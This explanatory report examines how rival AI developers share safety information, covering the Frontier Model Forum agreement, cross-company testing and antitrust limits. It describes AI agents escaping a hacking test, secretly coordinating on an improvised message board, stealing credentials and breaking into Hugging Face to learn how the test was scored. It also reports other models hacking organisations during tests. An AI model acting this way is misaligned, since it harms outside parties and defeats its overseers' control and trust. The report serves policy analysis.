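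### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that AI companies support. When it started in July 2023, one of its tasks was to set up secure ways for companies and governments to share information about AI risks. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of work by the members' experts and lawyers to decide what companies could share and what legal protection they needed. Before that work was finished, the Forum tried a less risky step, alerting researchers at other member companies to OpenAI's threat reports and to several *jailbreaks* (techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards) that Anthropic had published.

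All the members signed the agreement, and sharing under it is voluntary. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. What they share has to belong to one of three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model fail, and ways of corrupting the data a model learns from.
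- **Threats**, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including who the attackers might be and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern**, the Forum's name for dangerous capabilities. Its examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, hacking, and a model's ability to act on its own.

Incidents are not a separate category, but if an AI agent escaped from a test, its developer could share the flaw that let it out or the ability it had shown. It is less clear whether the developer could share other details, such as which warnings its staff had missed. The network engineers on NSP-SEC, by contrast, mainly discussed incidents in progress.

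The agreement also limits what a company may do with what it learns. The Forum lists nine permitted uses:

1. detecting threats and building up knowledge of attackers
2. developing models more safely, for example by creating training data that closes a known safety gap
3. preparing plans for responding to incidents
4. testing models for safety and security risks
5. strengthening safeguards against known methods of attack
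6. safety research
7. writing internal safety policies and compliance procedures
8. improving systems that watch for misuse or unauthorised access
9. finding and fixing weaknesses in the company's own systems

Suppose one member finds and shares a series of questions that gets its model to explain how to culture a dangerous virus. Another member may try the questions on its own model, train the model to refuse them and set up an alert for users who ask them, but it may not tell customers that the first company's model is unsafe. NSP-SEC had a similar ban, but it also expected its members to contribute and act. The Forum's public descriptions of its agreement mention no duty to act, no minimum contribution and no penalty for misuse.

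The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect members' intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law, but it has not published those arrangements. The exchange's narrow scope probably also helps, and gives companies' lawyers less to object to, because a company can warn a rival about a jailbreak without mentioning prices, release dates or how it trained the model.

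Some legal doubts remained more than a year after the signing. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that companies needed clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allowed them to share (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He said guidance would be especially valuable on hostile *distillation*, in which a company tries to copy the abilities of a rival's model by training its own model on the rival model's outputs.

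### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum argues that people often confuse information sharing with incident reporting and incident response, and that this confusion leads to badly designed rules.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an event, by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
| Between whom | Companies, researchers and governments, in all directions | Usually from a company to an authority | The company's own teams, affected parties and any outside help |
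| Purpose | To learn and prevent harm | To let an authority oversee safety | To contain the damage and recover |
| Usual basis | Voluntary | Law, regulation or an order | The company's own plans |

One event can involve incident response, incident reporting and information sharing. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a developer's test environment and gets into another company's server. The developer's engineers respond by stopping the agent, closing the gap and helping the other company recover. If the law requires it, the developer also reports the incident to the authority. It may then share information about the gap with its rivals so that they can check their own test environments.

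The Forum wants legal reporting duties to cover precisely defined events, and would leave near misses and early warning signs mostly to voluntary sharing. It warns that companies will hold back if taking part in a sharing group can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. This is plausible, but the Forum's members are also the companies that would have to report, so they benefit from narrow duties. Under this arrangement, regulators and the public might never hear of a near miss unless a company chose to tell them.

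When network operators posted to NSP-SEC about a live attack, they shared information and asked competitors for help in the same message. The Forum's agreement allows members to use information to prepare for incidents, but its published terms do not set up a joint response.

The Forum also points out that a duty to report does not ensure that anyone can respond. An authority may receive a notice within hours and have nobody who knows what to do with it. The Forum recommends that companies and authorities train staff, test their procedures and get to know the relevant outsiders before anything goes wrong. Such contacts kept NSP-SEC's members working together during the 2003 blackout.

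### Results from the first year

Member companies of the Frontier Model Forum have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum used what they shared to write guidance on how models should answer *dual-use* questions, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The guidance covers biology and hacking and includes sets of questions for testing models. In May, the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

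Neither the agreement nor the amount of information shared under it is public. If one company had supplied 95 of 100 jailbreaks exchanged in the first year and the other five had supplied one each, the Forum could still truthfully say that its members had shared information. The public also doesn't know how long companies wait before sharing a discovery, or whether they withhold the most serious ones.

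The evidence on network operators is imperfect, but it comes from more than one party. Packet Clearing House could compare what both parties to a peering agreement reported, and booters complained publicly when a Russian carrier blocked their forged traffic. The only evidence on the Forum's agreement comes from the organisation that runs the exchange, which depends on the participants for support. Its account may well be accurate, but it would probably write much the same thing if the sharing were modest.

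The Forum has a good reason to keep jailbreaks secret, since attackers could use them. That reason doesn't apply to a yearly total for each category, or to the typical delay between discovery and sharing. Totals could mislead, though, because a single dangerous-capability finding can matter more than a thousand jailbreaks. Meserole advised Congress that sharing channels should prioritize information people can act on over volume. Better evidence would be an example of a flaw that one member reported and another fixed before anyone exploited it. Neither of the Forum's accounts of the first year includes such an example.

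### Developers outside the agreement

Some well-known developers are not members of the Forum, including Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, Cohere in Canada and DeepSeek in China. The agreement covers only members, so a company that finds a jailbreak affecting many models can use this channel to warn five rivals, but not developers outside the Forum.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to pilot voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it still described this as future work. It has not named the companies or said how it would choose them. It also wants to explore sharing with governments, and to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. Meserole says many developers already have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

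As at NSP-SEC, each new participant can help but can also leak information. Vouching may not work for companies that existing members suspect of copying them. Meserole's testimony mentions accusations that DeepSeek distilled American models. Meserole also warns that distillation transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy if its maker releases it openly. The developers that are hardest to admit may therefore be the ones that most need the warnings.

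### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Companies can also cooperate outside the Forum. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies switched off or loosened some of their models' external safeguards because these would have interfered with the tests.

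One group of tests measured whether a model follows its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. In one test, the hidden instructions contained a password that the model had to keep secret, and a user asked for a poem whose lines would spell it out. Claude Opus 4 worked out what the user wanted and wrote a poem that spelled "mushroom" instead. In another case, it recognised the trick and declined to answer, but quoted the password while explaining why. Both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores on the main password test.

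The other results were mixed:

- The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks.
- In tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers.
- In tests of whether models scheme against the people using them, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour.

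These results do not show which company's models were safer. In one test, OpenAI replayed to Claude the same messages that human testers had developed to attack OpenAI's models. Claude did well, but the attacks had been designed for other models' weaknesses. OpenAI also knew its own models much better than Anthropic's, and warned against drawing sweeping conclusions.

The exercise is more informative about cooperation between the companies, each of which gave a direct competitor the chance to find and publish embarrassing faults. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes the two assessments as simultaneous, so neither company had to be tested first and hope that the other would reciprocate. If one had published a hostile or unfair report, the other could have done the same.

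However, the companies risked little. They tested models that were already on sale, and OpenAI used Claude through the same public interface as any customer. Apart from the loosened safeguards, it could have run most of its tests without Anthropic's help. OpenAI had also released a newer model, GPT-5, by the time the results came out, and could say that some of the weaknesses Anthropic had found were already smaller. Sharing a dangerous-capability finding about an unreleased model would have been a harder test of their willingness to cooperate.

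The exchange was useful to OpenAI, which said that Anthropic's tests included unusual situations that OpenAI's own did not emphasise, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing. OpenAI also concluded that common testing tools would make the exercise easier to repeat.

### The talks with Google

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, told a briefing in Washington that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been in contact about safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane compared this to airlines helping each other with safety, and said the companies did not need a waiver from antitrust law. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately comment.

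Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk quickly supported him. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the companies had begun their talks before the essay appeared, and that one subject was a new organisation to set safety standards for the industry.

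The talks show that senior people at rival companies can discuss safety privately before they have a formal structure for it. But the talks were about planning a standards body, and the companies have not said whether they also exchanged information about vulnerabilities or dangerous capabilities. Reports of the talks name only three of the Forum's six members.

Private talks among the largest companies also make smaller rivals suspicious. Two days before Lehane's briefing, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Gomez as saying that AI needs guardrails, and that the dispute is over who writes them and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere competes with the three companies and was not part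 of their talks, so Gomez had a commercial reason to object and no way to know what they were telling each other.

### How freely researchers can talk to outsiders

Much of the cooperation among network operators was between engineers who knew each other, without their managers taking part. AI researchers have similar ties, because they move between companies, publish together and often work on the same problems.

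*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is an example of researchers at rival companies agreeing on a safety problem in public. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and people can read it to check whether the model is planning something harmful. The paper calls this a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. Its authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as people from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several non-profits. But a published paper goes through each company's approval process and contains nothing that the companies want to keep secret, so it is less risky for the researchers than private conversations with people at rival companies.

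The paper's two lead authors, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, later joined OpenAI. In early October 2026, news broke that the company had dismissed both of them and Jasmine Wang, another member of its safety staff.

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. METR published its report in late August.

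OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, and it has not disclosed exactly what the three did.

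The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was still working out its policies during it. They say Korbak tried to follow those policies as they stood.

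Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. The letter says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, that he kept his managers informed, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Wang said OpenAI gave a different reason in her case, which was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking information to the press about the readability of OpenAI's newest models.

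The two accounts conflict on whether the rules were clear, and outsiders can't settle that without knowing which information OpenAI had in mind. Both could be partly right, because a researcher can follow colleagues' usual practice and still break a written policy, particularly in an investigation that whoever wrote the policy did not foresee. The researchers want to defend their reputations, and OpenAI has legal and commercial reasons to defend its decision.

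The case is only indirect evidence about contact between competitors, because METR does not sell models and OpenAI had invited it in. Balesni's work is more relevant because it involved rival companies, but OpenAI has not said that this work was the reason for his dismissal.

Even so, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. They know that two colleagues who worked closely with outsiders lost their jobs, but not exactly what those colleagues did wrong. Employees who can't tell where the limit is may decide it is safest to say nothing. The letter says this is already happening at OpenAI, but that is the view of three people who had just left, and no one has measured whether its staff now talk to outsiders less.

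The engineers who traced forged traffic could point to M3AAWG's confidentiality rules if their employers objected. The Forum's agreement might similarly protect an AI researcher who warns a rival about a jailbreak, if the researcher's company lets staff use it without asking for approval each time. The public descriptions leave out who at each company may share information and who has to approve it. The agreement also seems unlikely to cover work like Balesni's, which was about what kinds of models companies should build rather than a particular flaw or capability.

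The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules could restrict conversations that staff used to have freely, as Meier-Hahn feared for network engineers. But researchers would know before a call whether the company allows it.

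## Which safety information rivals can afford to share

Before a company can tell its researchers what they may discuss with competitors, it has to know which information it can share without losing too much of its competitive advantage. Engineers at competing American steel companies made that judgement informally in the 1980s, and the economist Eric von Hippel worked out when sharing benefited their companies.

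### Know-how trading between steelmakers

In *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), von Hippel studied minimills, steel plants that melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of starting from ore. About 40 American companies ran them, and many competed directly. According to an earlier working paper, *Cooperation Between Competing Firms* (1986), he chose the four largest companies from a trade magazine's list of 45 and six more at random. He interviewed managers who knew the production process, mostly by phone. Some of them said that an eleventh company, Quanex, behaved differently, so he added it.

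Managers at all ten of the original companies said they traded know-how with other steelmakers, in some cases with direct rivals. Sometimes a company trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. Only Quanex refused to trade. It made specialty steel, said secrecy was normal in that business, and thought it had nothing to learn from the others.

Von Hippel relied on the managers' own reports of how much they traded, and ten companies are a small sample. But the managers independently gave detailed and very similar accounts. In pilot interviews in other industries, he heard that trading was widespread among aerospace companies and rare or absent among makers of powdered metals.

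An engineer who got a call from a rival first judged how valuable the answer was. If it seemed vital to his company's position, he kept it to himself. If it was useful but not vital, and the caller seemed able to return the favour one day, he helped, though nobody kept formal accounts.

Von Hippel turned this judgement into a condition. Suppose two steelmakers have each made one discovery that the other lacks. Let V be what a discovery earns a company when the other company has it too, and let E be the extra it earns if the other company doesn't have it. (Von Hippel writes these as R and ΔR.)

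- If both share, each uses two discoveries and has neither to itself, so each earns 2V.
- If neither shares, each earns V + E from its own discovery.
- If only one shares, it earns V, and the one that kept quiet earns 2V + E.

Both rivals do better by sharing than by keeping quiet if 2V is more than V + E, that is, if the basic value of the knowledge (V) is greater than the extra profit from holding it alone (E).

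This is another prisoner's dilemma, because each company would earn most by taking the other's discovery and giving nothing back. A company that cheats gains E once and loses V − E in every later exchange. If the other company always notices, the earlier condition for repeated dealings simplifies to d ≥ E/V, where d is the weight a company gives to the next exchange. If V is $3 million and E is $1 million, d must be at least a third. If E rises to $2.7 million, d must be at least 0.9, and if E is more than V, no amount of patience makes trading worthwhile.

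Engineers don't always judge E correctly. One steelmaker earned an extra $140 a ton on a shape that only its mill could roll. It lost this advantage when its production staff apparently explained the technique to a competitor at an industry meeting, and its sales department was furious. AI companies have the same reason to worry about what their researchers say at conferences.

E can also change quickly. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally traded know-how freely but stopped when their companies were about to compete for an important government contract. After the award, they resumed trading the same know-how. Any competent company could have worked out the know-how for itself eventually, but not before the deadline. An AI developer may likewise be much less willing to share in the weeks before it releases a model.

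Von Hippel also suggested that rivals could benefit from sharing information on safety hazards, such as dioxin in the chemical industry. He offered no data, but his reasoning holds if one company's accident hurts them all. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* links growing support for slowing AI development to a series of alarming disclosures by developers. A company that expects a rival's accident to bring new restrictions on everyone would lose money by withholding a warning. For that company, E is negative, and it gains from sharing even if it gets nothing in return.

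### Four questions for safety information

Von Hippel's calculation is simple because steelmaking know-how is fairly harmless. An engineer could explain how to load a furnace faster without inviting a lawsuit or helping a criminal, and the caller could find out whether the advice worked by trying it. Safety information about AI is often different, so a developer has to ask four questions before sharing it:

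1. Does it reveal a competitive advantage?
2. Does it embarrass the company that shares it, or expose that company to legal liability?
3. Could it cause harm if it leaked?
4. Can the recipient check it?

A small extension of von Hippel's model covers all four. Let C be the loss a company expects from embarrassment, lawsuits and leaks when it shares, and let p be the fraction of the other company's information it can trust enough to use. If both share, each gets V from its own discovery and pV from the other's, and loses C. Sharing is better than mutual secrecy if pV is greater than E + C.

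Suppose V is 10 and E is 1. A company can test a warning about a jailbreak on its own model almost immediately, so p might be 0.9. If sharing the warning costs 2, both companies gain, because pV is 9 and the cost plus E is only 3. But a company may be able to rely on only half of what a rival tells it about an incident, and an incident report could lead to lawsuits that cost 6. Then pV is 5, the cost plus E is 7, and neither company shares. If something reduced the legal cost to 3, both would share.

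A company's own gains and losses from sharing safety information don't include the effects on members of the public whom a warning would protect or a leak would harm. Companies may therefore share too little, and may also be too careless with what they do share.

### Who learned of the Hugging Face break-in, and when

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

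The technical report that OpenAI published in August, together with the two companies' earlier notices, makes it possible to follow who knew what.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security staff traced an alert to the hacking test, and advised that the test did not have to stop. |
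| 5–6 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of the software that supplied them with program packages. OpenAI told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw they had used, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that AI agents had broken into its systems, and that it had told law enforcement. It did not know whose model was responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, which was a customer of Hugging Face, asked whether the break-in had affected its own data. |
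| 20 July | While investigating a new alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials that its agents had collected. It told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public. |
| 28 July | OpenAI announced that the agents had also used accounts on four other services, and said it would keep notifying service owners. |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, and METR published its investigation. |

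The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. On 17 July the two companies were in contact about the break-in, but neither knew that OpenAI's agents had caused it. They worked this out three days later by comparing evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

In its account of the initial response, OpenAI names affected companies and outside advisers, but no rival developer. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reports that by 24 July people in the industry were publicly asking for more information. Other developers could have used a warning in May or June, since METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. But OpenAI says that its incident-response leaders had not understood the significance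 of the message board by early July, so they could not have warned rivals about the danger before then.

### What the incident reports gave away

OpenAI could describe most of the incident without explaining how it builds its models. It had the right to remove anything non-public from METR's report, and used it to cut some numbers and some background on how it had trained and used the main model. It also limited METR to thirty direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report to the company. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from the cuts marked in the text. Even so, competitors learned that OpenAI had an unreleased model, similar in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol, that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

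Embarrassment and legal risk were much bigger obstacles. The details most useful to rivals were the warnings that OpenAI's staff had seen but not fully acted on, and a court could treat those warnings as evidence of negligence. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the incident would raise questions about liability and disclosure standards. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but that does not rule out carelessness. OpenAI's response involved outside lawyers and experts hired to assist them.

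OpenAI published the missed warnings anyway and conceded that some "could have triggered an earlier response", but Hugging Face had already made the break-in public. It is much less certain that OpenAI would have told anyone outside the company about the message boards if Hugging Face had not caught the agents. In another case, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health statistics website on 18 June. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made this public and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it.

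Removing the company's name would help only a little. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, so an anonymous report of hundreds of agents escaping from a hacking test would probably be easy to trace to one of them.

A leak would have been most dangerous in July. OpenAI's technical report describes how the agents got out and what they did next, and other companies use the same software. By the time OpenAI published the report, five weeks after its first notice, it had worked with JFrog to reproduce the flaws and test the fixes. The companies at risk needed the technical details immediately, but rival developers could have protected themselves with a much shorter warning to check whether agents in their tests could communicate.

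### Checking another company's account of an incident

Hugging Face was the victim, so it could check OpenAI's account against its own records, but a rival developer would have had nothing to compare the account with. METR's investigation shows how much work an independent check takes, even with the company's help.

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

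The investigation had large gaps. OpenAI set the dates and agreed with METR on a list of seven questions, which did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response. METR could not run the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers no longer could. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although that model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often accepted the agents' own view of what they were doing. This analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

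METR also admits that it knew while writing its report that the report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future. It says this affected some of its judgement calls, but it stands by its conclusions. An investigator who depends on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to be gentle, much like an engineer who will see his peers at the next conference.

Despite these limits, the investigation changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that the models broke in to obtain "test solutions". METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, because many already knew that their tasks were impossible. A rival that relied on the July notice might have secured its answer keys but left the impossible tasks in its tests. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that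 OpenAI first saw the incident mainly as a security problem and later as misalignment, meaning that the models were pursuing their task in ways the company did not want.

According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face also had to correct its account of how long the attack had lasted and clarify that the test's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's use of it. Companies that share news of an incident quickly will sometimes be wrong, so recipients need corrections as well as the first warning. The Decoder reports that METR wants developers to keep systematic records of such incidents and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

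### A testing fault at more than one developer

Vulnerabilities are easier to check, because a company can look for the same flaw in its own systems. One fault that affected at least two developers in 2026 was in how an outside company tested their models, rather than in the models' safeguards.

Irregular is a security startup that runs hacking tests for AI developers. Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three other organisations during testing. A week later, Meta announced that one of its models had reached the internet and hacked another company because of a "misconfiguration" in a test by Irregular. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that, according to Irregular, the misconfiguration was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed. Google's Gemini had also hacked three companies in May, in tests that Irregular ran. Google disclosed this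 only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it, and it isn't clear that the cause was the same.

In this case a company could share the flaw without describing the incident. Anthropic could have advised Meta to check whether its tests at Irregular could reach the internet, without revealing anything about how Claude works or mentioning the three organisations. Meta could have checked this itself, so it would not have needed to trust Anthropic.

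Irregular was in an even better position to give the warning because it knew who its customers were. If its contracts allowed it, Irregular could have alerted all of them without any developer contacting a rival. It is unclear whether it had warned Meta and Google before their announcements. OpenAI's report to JFrog worked similarly, because a software maker that has fixed a flaw can send the fix to every customer, including competitors of the company that found it.

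No common supplier can fix a jailbreak for everyone. If the same series of questions gets past the safeguards of five companies' models, each company has to retrain its own model or adjust its own filters, so the finder has to warn all five. A leak is also more dangerous than in the Irregular case, because anyone with an account could try the questions, whereas few outsiders could use a badly configured test.

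Judged by the four questions, jailbreaks are otherwise good candidates for sharing. Knowing about one gives a developer little lasting advantage, since a rival may find it independently and outside researchers often publish them. Disclosing one is less embarrassing if other companies' models have the same weakness. The recipient can try the jailbreak at once and will learn something even if it fails, since a jailbreak that works on one model may not work on another. A clever and cheap way of blocking jailbreaks may be worth much more to a competitor, but a company can keep its solution secret and still warn others about the flaw.

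The recipient could also use a jailbreak to make the sender's model misbehave in public. The Forum's agreement limits members to permitted uses of shared information, but a company that hears about a jailbreak outside the agreement can rely only on the finder's goodwill.

Safeguards can also fail by blocking people they should help. After the break-in, Hugging Face wanted to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the providers' safeguards rejected its requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. It reported the problem to the providers and published it. Other developers could test for this fault as easily as for a vulnerability, though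 nobody can use it to break in. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted security teams wider access to its models.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the value of knowing what is possible

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had found a dangerous capability in Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had kept under restricted access and not released to the public. Axios reported that the model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades.

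The announcement was a useful warning. Companies that run such software learned that they had to find and fix old flaws before attackers got similar models. Other developers learned that their next models could have the same ability and that they should test for it before release.

But competitors also learned from the announcement that such a model was achievable. Suppose a rival is considering spending $200 million to train a model equally good at finding flaws, and expects to earn $500 million if it works. If the rival puts the chance of success at 30%, the expected income is $150 million and the project isn't worth the money. Then Anthropic announces that it has such a model, without disclosing any method. The rival raises its estimate to 70%, the expected income rises to $350 million, and the project goes ahead.

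Details make this worse. A developer that reveals how large the model was, what kind of training produced the ability or how many attempts the model needed tells competitors where to look and how much to spend. But rival developers need some of the same facts to judge whether their own models are likely to become dangerous, so the warning is harder to separate from the trade secret than it is with a jailbreak.

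If Anthropic had privately warned only the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, criminals would have learned less, but its main competitors would have received the information directly. Von Hippel found that some steelmakers tried to avoid passing know-how directly to rivals, although they knew others might pass it on. Governments and software companies are commercially safer recipients because they are not trying to build a competing model.

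How much a developer loses by warning its rivals depends on how far ahead it is. An advantage worth $20 million a month is worth $60 million if rivals would catch up in three months anyway, and $480 million if they would need two years. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three months after Anthropic's announcement, so Anthropic's lead in hacking may have been short. OpenAI might have reached that level without the announcement, and we can't tell from one case how much such news speeds up competitors. But if developers usually reach the same abilities within months of each other, they have less to lose by sharing warnings than they may think.

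Embarrassment was a minor obstacle in this case, because a report that a model beats its competitors at a difficult task can be good advertising even if the task is dangerous. This also gives developers a reason to exaggerate. Government intervention was the greater risk. According to Axios, the announcement shocked the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. A company that expects officials to delay its next product may prefer to keep a similar finding quiet.

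Outsiders have trouble checking a finding about a model they can't use. If a model finds a flaw in a piece of software, the software's maintainers can confirm that the flaw is real, but this doesn't tell them how often the model failed or how much human experts helped it. Checking would be even harder if a developer reported that its model could help make a biological weapon, because a full test could itself be dangerous. The details could also harm people if they leaked, while knowing only that the model has the ability would be less useful to an attacker.

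Developers can avoid some of these problems by sharing the test instead of the result. A developer can give rivals the questions it uses to look for a dangerous ability without saying how its own model scored, as the Forum's members have already done with some question sets in biology and hacking. Each company can then test its own model and doesn't have to trust a competitor's claim. The choice of questions may still reveal something about what the developer has found, but much less than a score would.

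### The three kinds of information compared

Vulnerabilities are the easiest of the three to share, provided the recipients can keep them secret until fixing them. A company's lawyers are likely to be the main opponents of sharing an incident, and its product managers of sharing a capability finding. The table assumes that a company tells its rivals only what they need to protect themselves.

| | Incident | Vulnerability | Dangerous-capability finding |
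|---|---|---|---|
| Does it reveal a competitive advantage? | Usually little, if the company leaves out how it trained the model | Little, if the company keeps its own solution secret | Often a lot, because rivals learn what is achievable |
| Does it embarrass the company or expose it to liability? | Yes, especially if staff missed warnings | Somewhat, but less if rivals have the same flaw | Little embarrassment, but governments may intervene |
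| Could it cause harm if it leaked? | Yes, until the affected companies have closed the gaps | Yes, and a jailbreak is dangerous until every affected company has fixed its model | Yes if it includes methods, less if it only states that the ability exists |
| Can the recipient check it? | Only in part, because the company that had the incident holds most of the records | Yes, by testing its own systems | Rarely before release, though others can confirm individual results |

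## Antitrust law and the exchange of safety information

Even when warning its rivals would do a developer little harm, its lawyers may advise against it because of antitrust law. That law bars competitors from cooperating in ways that harm customers. In July 2026, four members of Congress introduced a bill to reduce the antitrust risk of working together on AI safety, but by autumn most of the debate was about whether developers should be allowed to slow development together.

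### Why the law is wary of talks between rivals

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or jointly limiting output, as illegal *per se*, which means a company can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it. A company that loses a private antitrust suit normally pays three times the damage it caused.

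Companies can also face antitrust liability just for exchanging information. If two rivals tell each other what they plan to charge next year, both can raise their prices without making an explicit deal. Lawyers therefore prefer that engineers not discuss prices, costs or release dates with competitors, and some prefer that they not talk to competitors at all.

Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete for work on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court replied that a group cannot justify a restriction by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

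### Sharing a warning and agreeing to wait

Suppose two developers are each about to release a new model to paying subscribers. One finds a jailbreak that probably works on both models and tells the other. Each developer fixes its own model and decides for itself when to release it, so subscribers get safer products and still benefit from competition.

Now suppose the two companies agree that neither will release its new model for three months. Subscribers keep paying $20 for the old models, and neither company has to worry about losing customers to the other. The delay may be worthwhile if the new models are dangerous, and either company could lawfully have waited on its own, but a court could see their agreement as one to limit output.

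When one AI company calls another to warn that the next generation of models may help people make weapons, the two are exchanging information. If the second company replies on the same call that it will hold its model back as long as the first does too, they are close to an agreement.

Nicholas Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) argues that policymakers already have the tools to ease developers' fears about working together on safety. His *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), published three months later, warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

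### The cybersecurity precedent

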